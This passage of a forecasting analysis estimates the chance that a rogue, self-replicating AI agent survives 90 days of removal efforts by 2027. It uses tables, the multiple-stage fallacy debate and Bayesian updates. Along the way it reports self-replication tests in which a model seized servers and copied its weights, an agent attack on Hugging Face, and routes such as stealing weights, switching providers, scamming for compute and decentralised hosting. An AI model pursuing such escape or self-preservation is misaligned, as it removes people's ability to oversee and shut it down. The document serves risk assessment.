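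A Yes on the loose reading is most likely to come from an agent that causes enough trouble that its victims act against it twice, but not so much that anyone keeps pursuing it until it is shut down. The strict reading requires an agent that frightens several governments and then survives their attempts to stop it, which is a much rarer combination.

### Estimates for an agent that has got started

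Suppose at least one agent with a capable model is running outside anyone's control. If the model is public, there are likely to be several such agents, and only one has to survive an effort to stop it. The chance that those affected make a proper effort in time is estimated at 60%, which allows for agents that nobody notices, nobody minds or somebody notices too late. If they do, the chance that an agent survives for 90 days is perhaps 45%. Victims acting separately have a poor record against malware that has already spread, but an agent needs better hardware than malware does and may never reach as many machines.

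If only closed models are capable enough, an agent is much less likely to survive, because the provider can cut off every copy that depends on its service. The 10% estimate of survival allows for an agent that moves between providers or steals its own weights.

The strict reading requires governments to join the effort to stop the agent by 2 October. A 10% chance of that seems fair, because they would join only against a serious threat, and even against Kimwolf they took about five months. The malware cases gave a 13–29% chance of surviving a joint operation, and 20% is near the middle of that range. The chance should be far lower for an agent that relies on a closed model, since the operation could include withdrawing the model from every customer.

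| Who has a capable model | Proper effort by those affected | Agent survives it | Joint operation by governments | Agent survives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, for three months or more | 60% | 45% | 10% | 20% |
| Only the companies that make closed models | 60% | 10% | 10% | 5% |

The 45% is the least well-supported figure here. Nobody tried to remove the copies in any of the replication tests, so the estimate relies on evidence from malware, a simple model and judgement. An estimate of 25% or 65% would also be defensible.

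## Combining the estimates into a probability

Four things have to be true for the question to resolve Yes, and the forecast is the product of their probabilities:

P(Yes) = P(ability) × P(start) × P(survival) × P(confirmation)

- *Ability*: a model that could keep an agent going for 90 days exists in time.
- *Start*: an agent using such a model is running with nobody directing it.
- *Survival*: those affected make a proper effort to remove the agent, and it lasts 90 days anyway.
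- *Confirmation*: the judges can be at least 90% sure of all this by 30 June 2028.

Each probability assumes that the earlier events have already happened. P(survival) therefore applies to an agent with a capable model that somebody has already let loose, not to a typical agent today.

The replication tests by Air and colleagues provide a real example of such a chain. Claude Opus 4.5 took over the target server in all 37 runs where it didn't refuse. It moved the weights in 32 of the 37, started the software that serves the model in 26 of those 32, and got an answer from the new copy in 6 of those 26. Multiplying the rates gives 6/37, or 16%, the overall success rate. Of the 31 failures, 20 came at the last step. Nobody has counts like these for the four factors above, so each has to be estimated by judgement.

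### An example with round numbers

Suppose an agent could get started through release by people or on its own initiative, and a forecaster chooses these illustrative inputs:

| Route | Ability | Start | Survival | Confirmation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release by people | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 12% |
| An agent's own initiative | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 1% |

The products for the two routes add up to about 13%. This sum double-counts cases where both routes lead to a Yes, but the overlap hardly matters because the total can't be below the 12% for release by people alone.

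### Inputs for the loose reading

The central values below come from the last three sections, except the one for confirmation. A reasonable forecaster could defend either the low or the high values.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable model public for three months or more | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Capable model closed, or public for less time | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| An agent starts, if the model is public | 90% | 98% | 99% |
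| An agent starts, if it isn't | 50% | 79% | 90% |
| Those affected make a proper effort in time | 40% | 60% | 75% |
| The agent survives it, if the model is public | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| The agent survives it, if it isn't | 3% | 10% | 25% |
| The judges can confirm it | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| **Chance of a Yes** | **0.8%** | **6%** | **23%** |

The low value for ability allows for the gap between tests and real use. Centrum.cz notes that Anthropic hasn't publicly shown an AI spreading by itself among real household devices. The high value assumes that open-weight models keep catching up quickly. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Jie Tang, the founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, expects to have an open model that rivals Anthropic's Fable by the end of 2026.

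The main reason to put the "Start" estimate below 98% is that the people who would release such an agent may not be very good at it, though only one of them has to succeed. A security specialist told Axios that much of the AI-written malware found in real use is poor, and that attackers' skills don't yet match their ambitions. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) describes a man who used a Google agent in March and April to run a botnet of eight computers in a dental clinic. He needed more than 200 sessions with it in about five weeks, so that agent was far from running without direction.

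The low value for effort is appropriate if the first agent is quiet or merely annoying. The high value assumes that the incidents of summer 2026 have made companies quicker to act.

Anthropic's study of cheap devices includes data that help estimate how long an agent's copies would survive. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), 92% of Mirai botnet infections were gone within 14 days when internet providers quarantined infected customers, compared with 74% when customers weren't notified. If infections disappear at a constant rate, they last 5.5 days on average with quarantine and 10.4 days without notification. If set-up takes 150 hours, copies have to last 6.3 days for an agent to keep growing, so quarantine alone could turn growth into decline. If set-up takes 50 hours, the agent would spread in either case. Mirai also disappeared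 whenever an owner restarted the device. An agent saved on disk would probably last longer, which is a reason for the high value.

Defenders may also have trouble using AI. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, safety rules stopped the leading American models from helping to analyse the attack, so Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026).

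The judges may struggle to confirm that the agent has no human owner. Records of at least two removal attempts will help, but victims may keep them private, and investigators can miss things even in their own files. Anthropic's first search of its test records missed a January incident because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found those runs only in August, while preparing files for METR. A 60% chance of confirmation seems fair, with 40% if companies stay quiet and 80% if the agent is widespread enough for many security firms to study.

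With the central values, the calculation for a public model is 0.35 × 0.98 × 0.60 × 0.45 × 0.60 = 5.6%. For a model that is closed or public too briefly, it is 0.25 × 0.79 × 0.60 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.7%. The total is 6.3%, or about 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.19 × 0.60 in terms of the four factors.

This result is half that of the round-number example because the survival factor is lower. The ability and start factors together are almost the same (0.54 here against 0.56 in the example). For survival, the example used 0.35 for release by people, while the 0.19 used here allows for agents that nobody properly tries to remove and for closed models that a provider can cut off.

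The range from 0.8% to 23% is wider than a forecaster's real uncertainty, because the probability reaches either end only if every central value is wrong in the same direction.

### The strict reading and the inputs that matter most

The strict reading uses the same estimates for ability and start. The chance that governments begin a joint operation in time is 10%, with a low of 3% and a high of 20%. The survival values for a public model are 13%, 20% and 29%, all taken from the malware cases. For a closed model, 2%, 5% and 10% seem reasonable. Confirmation is easier because several governments and at least two large companies will have investigated the agent, so its values are 65%, 80% and 90%.

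The central result is 0.6%. The result falls to 0.05% with every input at its low value and rises to 3% with every input at its high value.

The next table shows what happens if one input moves between its low and high values while the rest stay at their central ones.

| Input that changes | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 3.9–8.6% | 0.4–0.9% |
| Start | 5.6–6.4% | 0.6% |
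| Effort to remove the agent | 4.2–7.8% | 0.2–1.3% |
| Survival of that effort | 3.3–9.8% | 0.4–1.0% |
| Confirmation | 4.2–8.4% | 0.5–0.7% |

On the loose reading, the probability depends most on the estimate for survival, then on the estimate for ability. On the strict reading, it depends most on whether governments act together at all. The estimate for the agent's start barely changes the probability on either reading.

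### Whether multiplying stages gives answers that are too low

Some forecasters distrust this method. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and arrived at a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, calls the approach "a doomed methodology" and uses this case to argue that a person can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

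Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people don't update enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have been passed. If Trump had already passed four stages, Silver should have seriously doubted his own view of the race, and 50% for each of the last two was probably too low. Trump had passed four stages by late March 2016, and prediction markets then gave him a 75% chance. People also tend to avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so each extra stage lowers the product. They may also treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it.

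The blogger Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work by breaking it into stages, and Yudkowsky cited this as an especially bad example of the method. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replies that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones. He accepts that imagining those earlier successes is hard, but points out that businesses use the same method to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and that it works better than guessing the total. The comparison is only partly fair because a business can measure each step, which a forecaster of uncontrolled agents mostly can't do.

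The dispute has already affected forecasts about AI. Joe Carlsmith multiplied six conditional premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) to estimate the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2070. He warned that such an estimate is a lower bound, because the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. He also warned, in the other direction, that an argument with very few premises can hide how many conditions must be met.

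Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that multiplying superforecasters' median answers for those premises gave about 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. Part of this fivefold gap may come from multiplying medians from different people. The rest suggests that even very good forecasters give lower probabilities when they estimate stage by stage.

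Estimates can still differ widely when the argument has fewer stages. On a version with three premises, Carlsmith got 5% and Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, got 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares recommends also breaking the opposite outcome into steps. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland says that listing the steps to a disaster, instead of the steps to safety, may push people towards low numbers.

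Soares' check applies here. If a capable model is public, defenders have to stop every uncontrolled agent they try to remove. If there are twenty and defenders have a 97% chance of stopping each one, they have a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of stopping them all, so the chance that at least one survives is 46%. On these assumptions, the central value of 45% for survival requires defenders to fail only about 3% of the time. The main weakness of the calculation is that agents built on the same model would share many faults, so a method that stops one might well stop most of the others.

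Listing many separate routes to an event can also make it look too likely, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers can imagine a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure gadgets, a skilled hacker that breaks into data centres, or a model that scams people for computing credits. A forecaster who thought of ten such routes and gave each an independent 3% chance would get a combined probability of 26%, even if 0.1% would be more accurate for most of them.

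Small errors compound when the inputs are multiplied, even though multiplication is sound and four factors are not many. The central calculation has five inputs for each kind of model, and if each were a tenth too low, the result would be 41% too low. The best protection is to be willing to set an input at 98% when the evidence justifies it, and to check the product against an estimate made another way.

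### Other errors and how to spot them

Multiplying two probabilities as if they were independent gives the wrong answer when they are linked. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, there is a 55% chance of a capable public model and a 60% chance that an agent survives. If it is slow, the chances are 15% and 30%. The averages are 35% and 45%, the same as the central inputs, and multiplying them gives 15.8%. But the correct answer is the average of 0.55 × 0.60 and 0.15 × 0.30, which is 18.8%. A capable public model is a sign of fast progress, so the survival estimate should rise to 54% once there is one. Using 54% would raise the loose result from 6.3% to 7.3%. Two inputs are linked if the same piece of news would change both.

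If an input matches the headline result of a test, the forecaster has probably counted a laboratory success as a real one. La Nouvelle Tribune quotes Anthropic's researchers as calling GLM-5.2's success on unprotected simulated devices an upper bound on success in the real world. In TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, Trevor Horwitz of the security company TrustNet says that real networks are messy, with old systems, inconsistent settings and security tools that a test leaves out.

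Using the 45% chance of surviving victims' efforts in the strict estimate, instead of the 20% chance of surviving a joint operation, more than doubles the result. People often make the same mistake in arguments. A warning that AI could take over the whole internet describes something close to the strict event, while a prediction that self-copying agents will be a permanent nuisance is closer to the loose one. Someone who cites both in support of a single number is probably confusing the two events.

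*Ignoring cases that nobody detects.* It is an error to report the 6.3% as the chance that uncontrolled agents exist, because it covers only confirmed cases. Without the confirmation factor it is 10.4%, so about four in ten agents that survived a removal effort would not count. The question also leaves out agents that nobody properly tries to remove. The central inputs imply a 54% chance that a capable agent gets started, and in 40% of those cases nobody makes a proper effort to remove it in time. That adds a 22% chance of an uncontrolled agent that the question does not cover, though many such agents would soon run out of money or break down.

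*Personality self-replicators* mentions Moltbunker, a project advertised as letting agents run and copy themselves on a decentralised network with no gatekeeper. The post says Moltbunker is probably a scam but that a working equivalent could appear within a year. Such a network would make it harder to shut down the machines that run an agent's harness. The 10% for closed models leaves out this route and so might be somewhat low, but not by a large factor, because the model's provider could still cut the agent off.

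### Comparing the result with the base rate

The loose result of 6%, or 7% after allowing for linked factors, is below the base-rate range of 10–20%. Before averaging the two estimates, a forecaster should look for the assumption that makes them differ.

The base-rate formula includes an imaginary event, which raises its estimate. It also ignores what an agent has to do to survive and how certain the judges have to be. The decomposition accounts for both, but it is open to the biases that Yudkowsky and Carlsmith describe, most of which lower the estimate. So the true probability is more likely to be between the two estimates than outside them. The decomposition deserves more weight because it uses far more evidence. Giving its estimate of 7.3% twice the weight of 15%, the middle of the base-rate range, produces about 10%.

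For the strict reading, the starting figure of 1–6% assumed that governments would always mount a joint operation in time. If they did so in a quarter to a half of cases, the figure would fall to roughly 0.3–3%. The decomposition's 0.6% is near the bottom of that range. About 1% is a sensible estimate.

If the two methods' estimates had differed by a factor of ten, one method would probably have contained an error, and the forecaster would have needed to find it before averaging.

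### Two forecasters who disagree

The following inputs are for the loose reading. One forecaster expects the event before 2028 and the other doesn't.

| Input | Expects it | Doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| Capable model public for three months or more | 85% | 15% |
| Capable model closed, or public for less time | 10% | 15% |
| An agent starts, if the model is public | 99% | 90% |
| An agent starts, if it isn't | 95% | 40% |
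| Those affected make a proper effort in time | 85% | 50% |
| The agent survives it, if the model is public | 85% | 15% |
| The agent survives it, if it isn't | 35% | 2% |
| The judges can confirm it | 85% | 50% |
| **Chance of a Yes** | **54%** | **0.5%** |

The forecaster who expects the event can point out that the best closed models already do most of what is needed, and that open-weight models follow within months. In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of misbehaving agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (IBTimes UK, *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, 2026). That would be between March and September 2027, before the October cut-off. Agents can also build on each other's work. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) reports that around 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files before and during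 the Hugging Face break-in. Thousands of people could release agents like these, and only one agent has to survive. This forecaster would also expect such a case to be hard to miss, because so many people would be looking for one.

The doubter's best argument is that nothing like this has happened outside a test. Sharma also points out that the incidents of 2026 did not involve AI systems launching attacks independently in the wild. In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who advises OpenAI on severe risks, calls the Hugging Face break-in an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, considers people who use AI to improve their attacks the bigger current threat, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic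 Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026). Agents with human owners don't count for this question. No agent has yet had to earn enough money to keep running while defenders were trying to remove it, and the doubter expects the first attempts to fail quickly.

The two results differ by a factor of 100. Most of that difference comes from the estimates of whether a capable model will be public by July 2027 and whether an agent built on it can survive attempts to remove it. Each of these estimates differs by a factor of almost six, and together they account for a factor of 32. If the doubter adopted the other forecaster's figures for both and changed nothing else, the result would rise from 0.5% to 17%. Arguing about whether anybody would release such an agent would change the results very little.

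A forecaster who expects the event also has to be confident about every factor. If four factors are equal, each has to be at least about 84% for their product to reach 50%. The Trump example shows that estimates this high aren't absurd, but they leave little room for a delay in any factor.

### Updating on news in 2027

Suppose that by 30 April 2027 two security firms confirm that a worm run by an AI agent, with no human operator, has spread to machines belonging to several owners. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

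odds after the news = odds before × P(news if the answer will be Yes) / P(news if it will be No)

The starting probability is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If the question is going to resolve Yes, there might be a 50% chance of such a worm by the end of April, since the surviving agent could instead appear later or run quietly on rented machines. If the question is going to resolve No, there is perhaps a 10% chance that a worm appears by then but dies out. The first chance is 5 times the second, so seeing a worm by that date raises the odds to 5 to 9, a probability of 36%.

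The forecaster should also lower the estimate if no worm appears by the end of April. The overall chance of one by then is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.10, or 14%, so the chance of none is 86%. If none appears, the probability should fall from 10% to 0.05/0.86, or about 6%. Carlsmith makes the same point about the superforecasters. High numbers from them would have made him more worried, so low ones had to make him at least somewhat less worried. People often forget to lower their estimates in such cases because no event prompts them to.

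Early reports may be wrong. In November 2026 Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator all had technical failures, and the Secretary of Homeland Security said on television that a contact suspected a superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK reports that the causes were a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation. If a report of a worm is only 50% likely to be true, the forecast should rise to roughly 23%, instead of the 36% that would apply if the report were certain.

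The defenders' response is also evidence. Suppose they remove every copy of the worm within two weeks, and that removal this fast is 0.3 times as likely if the answer will be Yes as if it will be No. The odds fall from 5 to 9 to 1.5 to 9, or 14%. That is still above the original 10% because the worm showed that agents can spread in the real world, even though people can stop at least one of them.

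### Signs to watch

| Sign | Effect on the estimate | Multiply the odds by about |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmed AI-run worm on machines of several owners by the end of April | Raises it | 5 |
| In a test, an agent on an open-weight model finds and pays for its own computers for a month | Raises it | 2 |
| METR finds that agents could start rogue deployments that are hard to end | Raises it | 1.5 |
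| Defenders remove every copy of a spreading agent within two weeks | Lowers it | 0.3 |
| No capable open-weight model is public by 2 July 2027 | Lowers it | 0.2 |

METR's next assessment may come first. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of rogue deployments inside AI companies, METR expected that such deployments could become much more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the study in late 2026. The factor is small because the study covers agents on computers that the companies control. A reassuring result would also be less informative than it sounds, because companies could withdraw from the first study without anyone being told.

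The July date is the most useful of the signs that should lower the estimate, because it is certain to arrive. If no open-weight model is capable by then, the first row of the input table drops to zero. That leaves only closed models and late releases, so the 6% from the decomposition falls to about 1%. Forecasters would have to judge capability from published tests, which might understate it, so the factor of 0.2 allows for some mistakes.

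These factors aren't independent, so a forecaster can't simply multiply them. A good open-weight model could pass a month-long test and also power a worm, so a forecaster who has already updated on the worm should update much less on the test. The removal factor of 0.3 applies to the estimate after news that an agent is spreading has raised it.

If no effort to remove an agent is known to be under way after 2 October 2027, the estimate should fall almost to zero, because a Yes would then require an effort that the public hasn't heard about.
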